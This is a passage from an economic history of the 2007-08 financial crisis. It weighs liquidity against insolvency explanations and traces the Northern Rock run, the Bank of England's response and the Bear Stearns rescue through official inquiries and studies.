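*Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (King and Lewis, 2020) used much better data than earlier studies, which had mostly relied on the average Libor rate and five-year default swaps. King and Lewis used the rates that 17 individual banks reported for loans of one week to one year, estimated each bank's default risk over the same length of time, and allowed for banks that lied about their borrowing costs. From August 2007 to June 2013, the liquidity premium made up about three quarters of the three-month spread on average, and default risk about one quarter. But default risk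 accounted for most of the jump in spreads when Lehman failed, and for most of the fall after the Federal Reserve published its stress test results in May 2009. Those tests estimated how much capital each large bank would need in a severe recession.

Those averages include several calm years, so they do not directly describe the months before Lehman's failure. King and Lewis also measure liquidity mainly as whatever default risk and lying cannot explain, although their results do move with separate measures of the demand for cash. *Understanding liquidity and credit risks in the financial crisis* (Gefang, Koop and Potter, 2011) also attributes the surges in short-term spreads to liquidity, but finds that default risk mattered more for twelve-month loans. King and Lewis found the opposite pattern across maturities. Economists can divide much the same interest rates differently between liquidity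 and default risk, so an official in 2008 could not have settled the question with better statistical analysis.

### What a lower spread could not prove

Even if the TAF did lower the spread, that would not show that banks were solvent. A central bank can keep an insolvent bank going for months by replacing the lenders who leave. Lenders may also accept a low rate because they expect the government to rescue the borrower. In both cases the spread falls even though the bank still owes more than its assets are worth.

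The spread also left out many of the firms at the centre of the crisis. The 16 banks that set dollar Libor included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Royal Bank of Scotland, but not Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Washington Mutual or AIG. Investment banks could bid in the TAF auctions only through deposit-taking banks they owned. The economists were therefore arguing about how well the TAF had worked for a group that included few of the most fragile large firms.

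Whether a bank lacked cash or capital may have no fixed answer. Forced sales can wipe out a bank's capital, so its solvency can depend on whether its lenders stay. The table shows three invented banks that each owe $95 and would lose $8 if they had to sell everything quickly.

| | Value of assets if the bank can hold them | Value in a forced sale | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $106 | $98 | Solvent whatever lenders do |
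| Bank B | $100 | $92 | Solvent only if lenders stay |
| Bank C | $94 | $86 | Insolvent whatever lenders do |

Bank B's lenders are right to do whatever they expect the others to do, whether that is staying or running. A large enough promise of loans could save the bank, and so could $3 of new capital, which would let it pay everyone even after a forced sale. Loans cannot save Bank C. Most of the argument about 2008 is over whether the big firms resembled Bank B or Bank C.

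### Panic or insolvency

Gary Gorton, an economist at Yale, has long argued that 2007 was a bank run like those of the nineteenth century, except that those who ran were firms lending through repo and commercial paper. He compares subprime mortgages to a report of *E. coli* in minced beef. Very little of the beef is bad, but shoppers cannot tell which packets to avoid, so they stop buying minced beef.

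Later losses on the best-rated securities support this view. The economist Sunyoung Park calculated in 2011 that AAA-rated subprime securities issued from 2004 to 2007 had so far lost only 0.17 percent of their principal. In June 2008, the ABX had implied a loss of about 31 percent. If 2008 prices were that wrong, a bank that looked insolvent at those prices might have proved sound had it been able to keep operating. Bernanke (2018) found in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* that measures of the panic in short-term funding and securitisation predicted the depth of the recession better than measures of housing or banks' condition. On this view, banks could have absorbed the losses and the run caused most of the damage, so officials were right to begin by lending.

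Those who think the banks were insolvent can point out that lenders did not run at random but fled, with good reason, from firms with large mortgage losses. Some of the worst losses were on AAA-rated slices of collateralised debt obligations, which Park's figure leaves out. Banks such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had kept tens of billions of dollars of these slices. Wu found that almost every major jump in the spread followed a substantial rise in mortgage delinquencies, and that growing mortgage risk added about a percentage point to the spread between mid-2007 and late 2008. The Federal Reserve also lent through the TAF for nine months without restoring trust. Anna Schwartz, who wrote the standard history of American monetary policy with Milton Friedman, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2008 that the Federal Reserve had treated the crisis as a shortage of liquidity, when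 the basic problem was that nobody could tell which firms were solvent.

The recovery doesn't prove either side right. Park's figure dates from after governments had rescued the banks and the Federal Reserve had bought more than a trillion dollars of mortgage securities, which helped borrowers refinance and supported house prices. The end of the panic doesn't prove either side right either, because governments provided capital and guarantees at almost the same time in October 2008. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, so he had a record to defend. His findings are also about why the recession was so deep, and a panic could have deepened it whether or not the banks were solvent when the panic began.

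Most plausibly, the system contained banks of all three kinds, and falling house prices kept moving them from A to B and from B to C. If so, the Federal Reserve's choice of loans in December 2007 is easier to defend than its reliance on them the following summer. This also limits how much of the delay a mistaken diagnosis can explain. Such a diagnosis explains why the Federal Reserve chose loans better than it explains why it lent so little. Someone who believed in a pure panic should have wanted guarantees or loans large enough to convince every lender to stay, and $60 billion of auction loans to commercial banks fell far short of that.

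### Capital raised and dividends paid

Officials could have pushed for more capital without knowing whether a bank was like Bank B or Bank C, because new capital would have helped both. In a speech in May 2008, Bernanke did urge banks to keep raising capital.

Private investors had already supplied much of the capital, beginning with the foreign state funds that bought into American banks in the winter of 2007–08. By mid-August 2008, Bloomberg had counted about $500 billion in write-downs and credit losses at the world's large banks and securities firms since the start of the crisis, and about $350 billion in new capital. Losses were still growing, and the investors who had bought in over the winter had lost heavily, but an official could read the two totals as evidence that the market was solving the problem without public money.

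Private capital is also hardest to raise for the banks that need it most. An investor who put $5 into Bank C would raise its assets to $99 against debts of $95. Even if the investor received every share in the bank, those shares would be worth only $4. The other $1 goes to the creditors, whose claims are now safe. Either the creditors or the public must absorb that loss before a private investor will put money in.

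*Dividends and Bank Capital in the Financial Crisis of 2007–2009* (Viral Acharya, Irvind Gujral and colleagues, 2011) found that large banks kept paying out capital as substantial dividends even when heavy losses were widely expected. Citigroup paid more than $10 billion in dividends in 2007 and raised $7.5 billion from Abu Dhabi's state investment fund that November. In January 2008 it cut its dividend by about 40 percent, while Lehman Brothers increased its own by 13 percent.

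Acharya and colleagues also found that banks raised much of the new money by selling preferred shares, which promise a fixed dividend, and long-term debt that ranks behind their other borrowing. Regulators counted much of this as capital, so total capital held up better than common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first and that lenders cared about most.

Dividends at a weak bank are partly a transfer from its creditors. If the bank pays out $1 and then fails, its shareholders keep the dollar and its creditors lose one dollar more, so shareholders had little reason to object to dividends. A bank that cut its dividend alone also risked looking weaker than its rivals, as did a bank that borrowed alone at the discount window. The Federal Reserve had dealt with that stigma by letting banks borrow as a group. Supervisors could have pressed all the large banks to suspend dividends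 together, without public money or a vote in Congress, but they did not do so before Lehman failed.

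## Northern Rock and the findings of official inquiries

On 25 July 2007 the British mortgage bank Northern Rock raised its interim dividend by 30 percent. Seven weeks later it needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England, and customers queued outside its branches to take out their savings. Parliament, the government's auditors and the Bank of England later investigated, and their reports show almost day by day what British officials knew and did. Within a week of the August freeze, officials knew that Northern Rock was in trouble, so for this bank, at least, most of the delay was action lag.

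### How Northern Rock paid for its mortgages

In 1997 Northern Rock changed from a building society, a savings and mortgage bank owned by its customers, into a company with shareholders. *Shattered on the Rock?* (Milne and Wood, 2008) reports that its assets grew from £15.8 billion at the end of that year to £101 billion at the end of 2006. Over the same period, the share of its funding that came from ordinary savers fell from 63 to 22 percent. By then, securitised mortgages supplied 40 percent. Another 24 percent was wholesale borrowing, meaning loans and deposits from banks and other professional investors, and about half of that fell due within a year.

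Northern Rock's mortgages looked safe because the bank did no subprime lending and, according to its directors, its borrowers fell behind on payments at less than half the industry's average rate. They assumed that investors who had become nervous about risk would still want good mortgages. But the bank sold its mortgage securities in a few large batches each year, and the next, worth about £5 billion, was due on 17 September 2007.

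A bank can insure against being unable to borrow in the markets by paying other banks for a promise to lend to it. Countrywide, the American mortgage lender, borrowed $11.5 billion this way on 17 August. Northern Rock had much less cover of this kind. Its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, told Parliament that the bank had relied on having many different sources of funds, but that all of them had closed at once.

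Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had not prepared for that either. The FSA's rule on ready cash required a bank to survive one week without new wholesale funding. In June 2007 the FSA let Northern Rock use its own models to work out how much capital it needed. Under the new rules, the share of its mortgages' value that counted in the calculation fell from half to 15 percent. With the standard 8 percent requirement, the bank needed £1.20 of capital for every £100 of mortgages instead of £4, which is how it justified the higher dividend. In July the FSA told the bank that it was unhappy with the bank's tests of how it would cope in a crisis.

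### The first run

In *Reflections on Northern Rock*, Shin (2009) argues that professional lenders ran on the bank before the savers seen queuing on television did. The table shows where the bank's money came from before and after the crisis.

| Source of funds | June 2007 | December 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitised mortgages | £45.7 billion | £43.1 billion | −6% |
| Covered bonds (long-term debt secured on mortgages) | £8.1 billion | £8.9 billion | +10% |
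| Wholesale borrowing | £26.7 billion | £11.5 billion | −57% |
| Savers' deposits | £24.4 billion | £10.5 billion | −57% |
| Bank of England | none | £28.5 billion | |

The dates show that wholesale lenders began leaving before savers did. On 13 August, a month before anyone queued, Northern Rock warned the FSA that it would be in difficulty if markets stayed shut. It asked for the loan because it could not replace wholesale debt as it fell due. The totals do not show this order, because wholesale borrowing and savers' deposits fell by the same proportion. Some wholesale lenders probably left only after seeing the queues.

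Shin argues that the lenders left because losses elsewhere forced them to shrink their balance sheets, and the easiest way to do that was to stop renewing short-term loans, even to sound borrowers. Northern Rock was vulnerable to this because it had only about £1.70 of ordinary shareholders' money for every £100 of assets. When lenders suddenly wanted the bank to have more shareholders' money relative to its assets, it could do so only by selling mortgages, which nobody was buying.

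Milne and Wood put more of the blame on securitisation, because Northern Rock had to keep selling new securities to pay off old ones. Shin gives it a smaller role, since only 23 percent of the securities outstanding at the end of 2005 fell due the following year. All three agree that the failed September sale left the bank without £5 billion it had counted on.

### Five weeks of private talks

The FSA contacted the firms it thought were at risk on Friday 10 August, the day after the freeze. Northern Rock replied on Monday. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, heard about it on Tuesday. Alistair Darling, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), heard on Wednesday. On Thursday the bank's chairman rang King, and they discussed an emergency loan. Officials announced one four weeks later.

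They spent most of that time hoping that markets would reopen or that another bank would buy Northern Rock. One large high street bank was interested for two or three days, but it wanted to borrow about £30 billion from the Bank of England for two years without paying a penalty rate. King advised against the loan, and Darling agreed. Neither thought a central bank should make commercial loans to a healthy company. Lawyers advised that such a loan would be illegal state aid under European competition law, and both men concluded they would have to offer any other bidder the same terms.

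Applegarth believed that news of a bid from a well-known bank would have prevented the run. King thought that a public offer of £30 billion to anyone willing to take Northern Rock would have been "a disaster" for it. They also disagreed about what the bidder had asked for. Applegarth described a backstop like the one Northern Rock later received, while King remembered "one pretty vague telephone call". By the end of the year, the Bank of England had lent Northern Rock nearly as much as the bidder had wanted, though at a penalty rate.

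### King's case against cheap lending

Other British banks also sought help from the Bank of England. In August they had asked it to lend for longer, accept a wider range of collateral and drop its penalty rate. King explained his refusal in a letter of 12 September to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which oversees the Treasury and the Bank.

King was willing to supply extra overnight cash, and he accepted that a central bank should lend to a solvent bank in temporary difficulty if its failure would do serious economic damage. But he objected to cheap long-term loans for every bank that wanted one. He wrote that they would insure risky behaviour after the event, and that this "sows the seeds of a future financial crisis" (O'Donnell, 2007, *BOE's King Loath to Aid Market, Cites Moral Hazard*).

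Suppose, for illustration, that a panic comes once every ten years and costs an unprepared bank £300 million in forced sales. A careful bank spends £20 million a year on credit lines that protect it, or £200 million over the decade, and so saves £100 million. If the central bank lends cheaply in every panic, the unprepared bank's loss falls to £50 million, and the careful bank has spent £150 million more than its rival. Its shareholders will question that spending, and by the next panic there will be fewer careful banks and larger losses to cover. If the central bank instead charges enough to bring the unprepared bank's cost to £250 million, it can stop the panic and still leave banks with a reason to protect themselves. This is why King insisted on "an appropriate penalty rate", as quoted in the Birmingham Post's *King warns banks over risky*.

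The worry goes back at least to 1802, when the banker Henry Thornton wrote that relief should not be so quick and generous that reckless banks escape the consequences of their mistakes, nor so slow and meager that everyone else suffers. Northern Rock's conduct after its rescue gave King's view some support. A parliamentary committee was appalled that the bank kept making high-risk loans after the Treasury had put in billions of pounds, according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*.

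But King's position also depended on a forecast. Milne and Wood recount two other reasons he gave for refusing: the banking system as a whole was strong enough to take back the assets of its off-balance-sheet vehicles, and investors would gradually work out what those assets were worth. If both were true, refusing would do little harm, and it made sense to protect incentives for the future. But if large banks were themselves short of capital, refusing could do great harm. Moral hazard and misreading the danger therefore partly overlap as explanations for the delay, because the less serious officials thought the crisis was, the more sensible it seemed to withhold help on principle.

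The Bank of England's directors met on the day of the letter, and "several Directors" congratulated King on the argument, according to minutes released seven years later and quoted in Bdaily (2015). The chairman of the FSA told the meeting that the problems were "ones of liquidity, not institutional insolvency", according to HuffPost's *Bank of England crash court*. Nobody had told the directors that the Bank was about to make what it considered its most significant rescue loan since the 1970s, and they found out only at an emergency meeting the following evening.

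### The queues and the guarantee

Officials planned to announce the loan on Monday 17 September, which would have given Northern Rock a weekend to prepare its website for a rush of customers. When rumours reached the markets on Thursday, officials brought the announcement forward to 7 a.m. on Friday. The BBC reported the loan at 8.30 p.m. on Thursday. The next morning, the Bank of England's *Liquidity Support Facility for Northern Rock plc* (2007) described the trouble as "current liquidity problems", and the full statement included the FSA's judgement that the bank was solvent, but customers still started queuing.

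Northern Rock's depositors had good reason to withdraw their money, because deposit insurance fully covered only the first £2,000 in an account. It covered 90 percent of the next £33,000 and nothing above that.

| Savings in the bank | Insured amount | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | £2,000 | none |
| £10,000 | £9,200 | £800 |
| £35,000 | £31,700 | £3,300 |
| £50,000 | £31,700 | £18,300 |

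If the bank failed, savers could also expect to wait months for the insured part of their money, because Britain had no special procedure for failed banks and an ordinary liquidator would have frozen the accounts. Someone with £35,000 who saw a 1 in 20 chance of failure faced an expected loss of £165 and the risk of months without their money. They could avoid both by spending a morning in a queue. King later said that once the run had started, it was rational to join it.

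The queues also made the run look worse than it initially was. Northern Rock had only 72 branches, many with a couple of counters, and money-laundering checks meant that a large withdrawal could take 15 minutes. Most people withdrew their money by internet, telephone or post. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), savers withdrew £4.6 billion during the run, nearly a fifth of what they had held in June.

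Darling decided on Sunday that only a government guarantee would stop the run. Officials needed another day to settle the terms, and on Monday evening he announced that the government would guarantee all existing deposits. The run then stopped. In October the FSA extended the insurance scheme to cover all of the first £35,000 at any bank.

Officials knew that the loan might frighten savers as well as reassure them, yet they had no guarantee ready. King thought it would have been "irresponsible" to announce one together with the loan, because people would have asked why the bank needed it. That was a reason not to announce a guarantee too early, but officials could still have drafted one. *The run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's report of January 2008, criticised the deputies of King, Darling and the FSA's chairman for failing to plan for a guarantee.

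Northern Rock's former managers blamed the leak for the run. A witness from the Financial Times told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2009) that the bank had a flawed business model and that the BBC's report had not changed the outcome. The leak probably made the first day more chaotic, but it is less clear that savers would have stayed calm if they had heard the same news on Monday, under the same insurance rules.

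The government spent the next five months looking for a buyer. It nationalised the bank in February 2008, when Darling judged that neither remaining proposal offered taxpayers enough value for money, according to Channel 4 News' *The great Northern Rock bank run*. Virgin Money bought the healthier part in 2011, at a loss to taxpayers of around £400 million.

### The reversal

The loan to Northern Rock was consistent with King's letter, which had accepted emergency loans to individual solvent banks. But King reversed his position on 19 September, a week after the letter, by offering £10 billion to the whole market, as The Independent's *Credit crisis* reported. Banks could borrow for three months and use mortgages as collateral. King told Parliament the next day that he had weighed moral hazard against the strains that had appeared in the banking system that week, according to The Independent's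 *Bank chief defends money market cash injection*.

King gave way on the length of the loans and on collateral, but banks still had to pay at least one percentage point more than the Bank of England's main rate. Even so, the change hurt his credibility. In *The Bank of England loses a game of chicken*, Wolf (2007), who had supported the hard line, thought that King had done himself more damage by abandoning it than by his handling of Northern Rock.

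Moral hazard therefore explains only a delay in lending in Britain, which lasted about six weeks, from the freeze to 19 September. It cannot by itself explain why the government took another year to put capital into the large banks.

### Three central banks

The Treasury Committee found that the Bank of England was the only one of the three main central banks to take no special measures in August 2007.

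| Central bank | Special measures in August 2007 | Mortgage securities as collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | None | Not accepted in its regular lending |
| European Central Bank | Unlimited overnight loans on 9 August, then €40 billion for three months | Accepted |
| Federal Reserve | Extra cash, a cheaper discount rate and loans of up to 30 days | Accepted at the discount window |

King called the contrast a myth. He told Parliament that the European Central Bank was lending no more in total than before the crisis and had only moved some of its lending from one-week to three-month loans, while the Bank of England was lending almost 30 percent more. He was right about the totals, but banks were asking for longer loans against assets they could no longer sell, and the European Central Bank provided those loans.

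The Bank of England's regular lending facility was also hard to use discreetly. It charged one percentage point above the main rate, and markets took borrowing from it as a sign that a bank had made a mistake. Barclays used it in late August and suffered for it. American banks similarly feared using the discount window, though the Federal Reserve's Term Auction Facility later reduced that fear.

For Northern Rock, the rules on collateral mattered most. Nearly all its assets were mortgages, and it had few government bonds to pledge, so it could not have borrowed enough even if the facility had been anonymous. The special loan of 14 September let it pledge securities backed by mortgages. *Paper Covers Rock, But Rock Wins* (Buiter, 2007) quotes Northern Rock's statement that this collateral was similar to what many eurozone banks were already using. A eurozone bank with the same assets could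 have pledged such securities without a special loan.

Collateral rules explain less about which banks got into trouble. Darling pointed out that smaller German banks had needed rescuing and several American lenders had closed, although their central banks lent more freely. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many of those firms had bad mortgages, while Northern Rock's were mostly good. IKB, one of the German banks, also needed rescuing before the European Central Bank had done anything unusual. Applegarth claimed that some European banks relied even more on wholesale funding and had survived. Milne and Wood reject this, citing the European Central Bank's view that no eurozone bank had such an extreme model. So no eurozone bank is a close enough match to show how Northern Rock would have done under eurozone rules.

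### Whether earlier lending would have saved the bank

People who argued about earlier lending often had different policies in mind. King said the Bank of England would have had to put a "massive amount" of cash into the markets for other banks to lend to Northern Rock, far more than the Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank had supplied, because banks were keeping cash for their own needs. The Treasury Committee concluded that nobody could know whether a general offer of cash in August would have been enough, but that one in September almost certainly would not. Milne and Wood also think such an offer is very unlikely to have worked.

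Willem Buiter, a former member of the Bank of England's interest rate committee, argued instead that from 9 August banks should have been able to borrow directly from the Bank against mortgages. In that case "odds are that Northern Rock would still be a viable bank", according to socialscience.international's *Why Didn't The Bank of England Adopt The Discount Window Rule Book*. King's answer does not apply to this proposal, because Northern Rock would not have depended on other banks to pass the money on.

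Northern Rock probably had enough collateral to replace its lost wholesale funding with loans from the Bank of England. At the end of 2006 it had about £87 billion of loans to customers, and its securitised mortgages and covered bonds came to about £46 billion, which left roughly £40 billion to pledge. If the Bank of England had lent 90 pence per pound of mortgages, Northern Rock could have replaced all £15.2 billion of the wholesale money that left by December 2007 by pledging £17 billion of them. It had enough mortgages to borrow the same amount even if the Bank of England, worried about their quality, had lent much less per pound.

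Each mortgage that Northern Rock pledged to the Bank of England would have left less for savers and unsecured lenders to claim if it failed, giving them more reason to withdraw their money. Investors would probably have noticed borrowing on this scale, as they did with Barclays. The securitisation market was still closed the following March, so Northern Rock could not have gone back to funding itself that way. In socialscience.international's *(Northern) Rock*, Buiter himself doubted that the bank was merely short of cash.

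Earlier lending on eurozone terms would therefore probably have got Northern Rock past 17 September and might have prevented the queues. It would have given the bank time to shrink or find a buyer, but would probably not have saved it as an independent company.

Secrecy might also have helped. In October 2008 the Bank of England lent up to £61.5 billion to two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), without disclosing it for more than a year. Officials had considered a secret loan to Northern Rock, but lawyers advised that European rules on market disclosure were an obstacle, and the Treasury Committee accepted that the news would have leaked. By late 2008 so many banks were borrowing from the Bank of England that two more borrowers attracted less notice.

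### What the inquiries could see

The Treasury Committee finished its report four months after the run. It questioned the main officials in public, called Northern Rock's directors "the principal authors" of the bank's difficulties, and found that the FSA had "systematically failed" as a supervisor. But many of its witnesses were defending their own decisions, and it had no easy way to settle conflicts such as the one over the £30 billion loan. Milne and Wood's study is not an independent check on the committee's findings, because it relies heavily on the same testimony and Wood was the committee's adviser.

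In 2008, the FSA published an internal review of its supervision. Milne and Wood noted a remarkable contrast between the review and what the FSA's leaders had told Parliament a few months earlier. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said that officials had done little about a weakness in the Treasury's preparations identified in 2004. Parliament did not pass a law for handling failed banks until February 2009.

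The minutes released in 2015 are good evidence of what the Bank of England's directors heard, but much weaker evidence of what King knew, because he and his staff had kept the Northern Rock rescue from the directors. The BBC's *Bank of England was unaware of impending financial crisis* reports that on 12 September 2007 the directors were told that the past month had proved the "sense and strength" of the system in which the Treasury, the Bank and the FSA shared responsibility.

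*Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012) had the best access of these inquiries, drawing on all the Bank of England's records and interviews with many of those involved. It is mainly about the secret loans of 2008, but it also explains why officials found it hard to see trouble coming. The Bank of England monitored the financial system as a whole, while the FSA monitored individual banks. The FSA's data on banks' cash lacked detail and were not forward-looking. The Bank of England had warned for years about banks' reliance on wholesale funding, but in 2006 it put the chance of serious trouble at a very large firm "close to zero". In October 2007, a month after the queues at Northern Rock, it thought the risk had risen only slightly.

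The Northern Rock crisis changed what officials monitored. By the end of September 2007, the Bank of England was receiving daily reports on the cash position of HBOS and two smaller mortgage banks. In November its staff listed why HBOS was vulnerable, and a committee of directors heard that the FSA was in talks with two institutions code-named "Tiger" and "Badger", according to the Bank of England's *Meeting of Transactions Sub-Committee of Court* (2007). By mid-April 2008 the FSA, the Treasury and the Bank of England had a detailed plan for HBOS. That month the Bank of England also began lending banks Treasury bills against mortgage securities.

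Officials were slower to worry about RBS, whose business looked less like Northern Rock's. The FSA did put it on a watchlist in December 2007 because it was short of capital, and made it raise more from its shareholders in April 2008. This was not enough, and in October the government had to provide capital to both RBS and HBOS. King said in 2012 that the Bank of England had tried to persuade others that banks needed more capital sooner, but should have tried harder.

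## The Bear Stearns rescue and the calm that followed

Six months after the queues at Northern Rock, American officials faced a run on a much larger firm. Bear Stearns had nearly $400 billion of assets, and it ran out of cash in less than a week. The Federal Reserve arranged a rescue over a weekend, and markets were calmer for much of the spring and summer. Lehman failed six months after the rescue. By then officials had seen how an investment bank loses its funding, and since March they had kept staff inside the four remaining investment banks. They had far more warning about Lehman than about Bear Stearns, so these months are a good test of how officials acted once they had recognised a danger.

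### From 10 to 24 March 2008

Bear Stearns had been weakening since two of its hedge funds failed in the summer of 2007. It took nearly $1.6 billion of subprime assets from one of the funds onto its own books, and in November it wrote down its mortgage assets by $1.9 billion, according to inquiry commission extracts published by Crane Data. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Final Report* adds that Bear's repo lenders, mostly money market funds, asked for more collateral and higher interest that autumn.

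In the week of 10 March, traders heard rumours that European firms had stopped dealing with Bear Stearns. *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (Geithner, 2008) describes how hedge funds then withdrew their cash and some large investment banks refused trades that would expose them to the firm. The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study, reports that the firm's ready cash fell by $16 billion in a week. On the night of Thursday 13 March, its board discussed drawing on its bank credit lines, but these totalled only $2.8 billion, and the firm expected to lose $12 billion to $15 billion within two days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the investment banks, told the Federal Reserve that Bear Stearns would file for bankruptcy in the morning.

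In *Senate Hearing 110-974*, SEC chairman Christopher Cox said that throughout the week leading up to its sale, Bear Stearns had more capital than the rules required. He was surprised that lenders refused to lend to the firm even against US Treasury securities. The SEC required investment banks to be able to survive a year without unsecured loans, but it assumed in its tests that someone would always lend against good collateral.

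Officials argued overnight about whether to lend, and Dudley was among those opposed. On Friday morning the Federal Reserve lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan, which passed it on to Bear Stearns against $13.8 billion of collateral. JPMorgan would owe nothing if Bear Stearns failed to repay, so the Federal Reserve bore the risk of lending to an investment bank. To make the loan, the Federal Reserve had to use Section 13(3) for the first time since the Great Depression.

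The Federal Reserve had authorised the loan for up to 28 days, but it did not calm lenders even on the first day. Bear Stearns shares rose by about 10 percent, then fell by nearly 40 percent in the first half hour of trading. Geithner called State Street, a Boston bank, to remind its managers that the Federal Reserve was backing Bear Stearns, but they still refused to lend to it overnight. The announcement had revealed that Bear Stearns could not fund itself, without showing that it was solvent. Money and Banking's *Liquidity Runs* argues that once wholesale lenders doubt a firm's solvency, their run is nearly impossible to reverse. At 6.30 that evening, Paulson and Geithner told Bear Stearns's chief executive that he had until Monday morning to find a buyer.

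JPMorgan was the only bidder willing to stand behind Bear Stearns's short-term debts, but on Sunday its executives said they were worried about how much risk they would take on. By Geithner's account, the Federal Reserve had no authority to buy shares in either firm and was not prepared to guarantee Bear Stearns's debts, but it could lend against collateral. It agreed to lend $30 billion against Bear Stearns's assets. JPMorgan then offered $2 a share for the firm, whose shares had peaked at $168 a year earlier. The agreement had flaws, including in JPMorgan's guarantee of the firm's debts, and the parties spent the next week renegotiating. On 24 March JPMorgan raised its offer to $10 a share, gave a firmer guarantee, and agreed to absorb the first $1 billion of losses on the assets.

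To carry this out, the New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane to buy about $30 billion of assets that JPMorgan did not want. When the deal closed in June, the New York Fed lent Maiden Lane $28.82 billion and JPMorgan lent it $1.15 billion, according to the New York Fed (2008). JPMorgan would be repaid last. The table shows how the two lenders would share losses, ignoring interest and expenses.

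| Cash the assets eventually raise | JPMorgan loses | New York Fed loses |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $29 billion | $0.97 billion | nothing |
| $27 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.82 billion |
| $24 billion | $1.15 billion | $4.82 billion |

A loss of less than 4 percent on the assets would use up JPMorgan's share. The arrangement was legally a loan, but it put the public in much the same position as an investor who had bought the assets. The Federal Reserve had therefore gone well beyond lending to cover a cash shortage, though only for one firm.

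The Federal Reserve offered the other investment banks only loans. On 11 March it had announced the Term Securities Lending Facility, which would lend them Treasury securities in exchange for mortgage securities that were harder to borrow against. On 16 March it added the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which lent them cash overnight at the discount rate. If repo lenders stopped lending to one of these firms, the PDCF could replace much of their money, so lenders who knew this had less reason to stop.

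### The calm

On 3 April Geithner told the Senate that the Federal Reserve's actions had brought "a measure of tentative calm". Bernanke said at the same hearing that markets had improved somewhat but were still under considerable stress. In May the Dow Jones index of American shares came within 8 percent of its record high. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *March to August 2008* quotes Morgan Stanley's treasurer, who remembered markets as "surprisingly stable" from a month after the rescue until September.

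The calm did not extend to the investment banks' shares. At the Federal Open Market Committee (2008) meeting of 24 and 25 June, Dudley said that insuring the investment banks' debt with credit default swaps cost much less than in mid-March, but their share prices were still depressed and an index of financial shares had fallen to a new low. He thought the PDCF and the rescue of Bear Stearns were important reasons for this difference. The rescue had protected Bear Stearns's lenders in full and left its shareholders with $10 a share. Investors who expected the next rescue to follow the same pattern could worry less about an investment bank's debt and still have reason to sell its shares. Default swap premiums had become a poorer measure of how sound these firms were, because they partly reflected how likely the government was to step in.

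Most members of the Committee were more worried about inflation. Fisher pointed out that Dow Chemical had raised its prices by 20 percent and, shortly afterwards, by another 25 percent. James Bullard, the new president of the St. Louis Fed, said the rate cuts of January and March had been partly insurance against a very serious downturn, which "has not materialized". Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, also thought the next change in rates was more likely to be up than down, but he was in less of a hurry to raise them. Bernanke noted that mortgages, car loans and corporate bonds all carried higher interest rates than a year earlier, despite the cuts. The Committee voted nine to one to hold its rate at 2 percent, with Fisher voting for a rise.

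The European Central Bank raised its main rate from 4 to 4.25 percent on 3 July because of inflation. The Federal Reserve held its rate again on 5 August. Dudley said at that meeting that investors thought a rise was more likely than a further cut, according to the Federal Open Market Committee (2008) transcript.

Bullard also argued in June that the danger had passed because panic depends partly on surprise, and few people would now be surprised if certain firms failed. He thought failures could therefore "be handled in an orderly way". This was reasonable, and other officials made much the same argument about Lehman in September. But a lender who expects a firm to fail prepares mainly by getting ready to pull its money out before others do. Rosengren told the same June meeting that, before Lehman raised new capital, financial institutions in Boston had been deciding whether to start running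 from it. Lehman's troubles did not surprise these institutions, yet they were close to causing a run.

### Losses beneath the calm

In June, Lehman announced a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion and raised $6 billion of new capital. Dudley told the Committee that the loss was much larger than investors had expected, but that Lehman's short-term lenders had mostly been patient. Many of them said they had stayed because of the PDCF. Lehman did not borrow from it during those weeks, but Dudley was confident that the firm "would have been in great difficulty without it".

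On 11 July the government closed IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender. Depositors with more than the insured amount lost money, which unsettled customers and investors at other regional banks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also in trouble by then. In late July Congress passed a law letting the Treasury support them. Even then, investors valued Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed $2.2 trillion of mortgages, at only about $5 billion.

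At the end of July, Merrill Lynch showed how much a weak firm had to give up to clean up its books. Dudley described the details to the Committee in August. Merrill sold collateralised debt obligations with a face value of $30.6 billion for $6.7 billion. It had valued them at $11.1 billion a month earlier, so the sale added $4.4 billion to its losses. Merrill also lent the buyer three quarters of the price, with no claim on the buyer if the securities fell further, so it received only about $1.7 billion in cash. It raised capital at the same time by selling shares so cheaply that existing shareholders' stakes reportedly shrank by 38 percent. A promise to an earlier investor, the Singapore state fund Temasek, cost it another $2.5 billion.

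Any firm with similar securities now had reason to wonder how much they would sell for. Dudley still judged that the news since June, though more bad than good, had not caused a panic like the one in March. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked whether the trouble was likely to last another twelve months or longer.

### What supervisors did with the time

The New York Fed and the SEC sent teams to Lehman, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley within days of the Bear Stearns rescue. On 25 June, Art Angulo of the New York Fed told the Committee that the teams were monitoring the firms' cash and capital because the Federal Reserve might have to lend to the firms, but were not conducting bank examinations. For example, they had not checked the values Lehman put on its commercial property. Angulo warned that relying on the firms' figures carried some risk to the Federal Reserve's reputation.

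The teams had begun by asking each firm what would happen in a run like the one on Bear Stearns. "No one would have passed the test," Angulo said. Officials then asked whether a full run was a fair standard and designed a milder test, with assumptions drawn from the firms' own replies. The milder test assumed that lenders would withdraw 20 percent of repo loans backed by easily sold assets and 50 percent of those backed by harder-to-sell assets. In a full run, both figures would approach 100 percent. A firm with $60 billion in loans of the first kind and $40 billion of the second would have to replace $32 billion in the milder test and nearly $100 billion in a full run.

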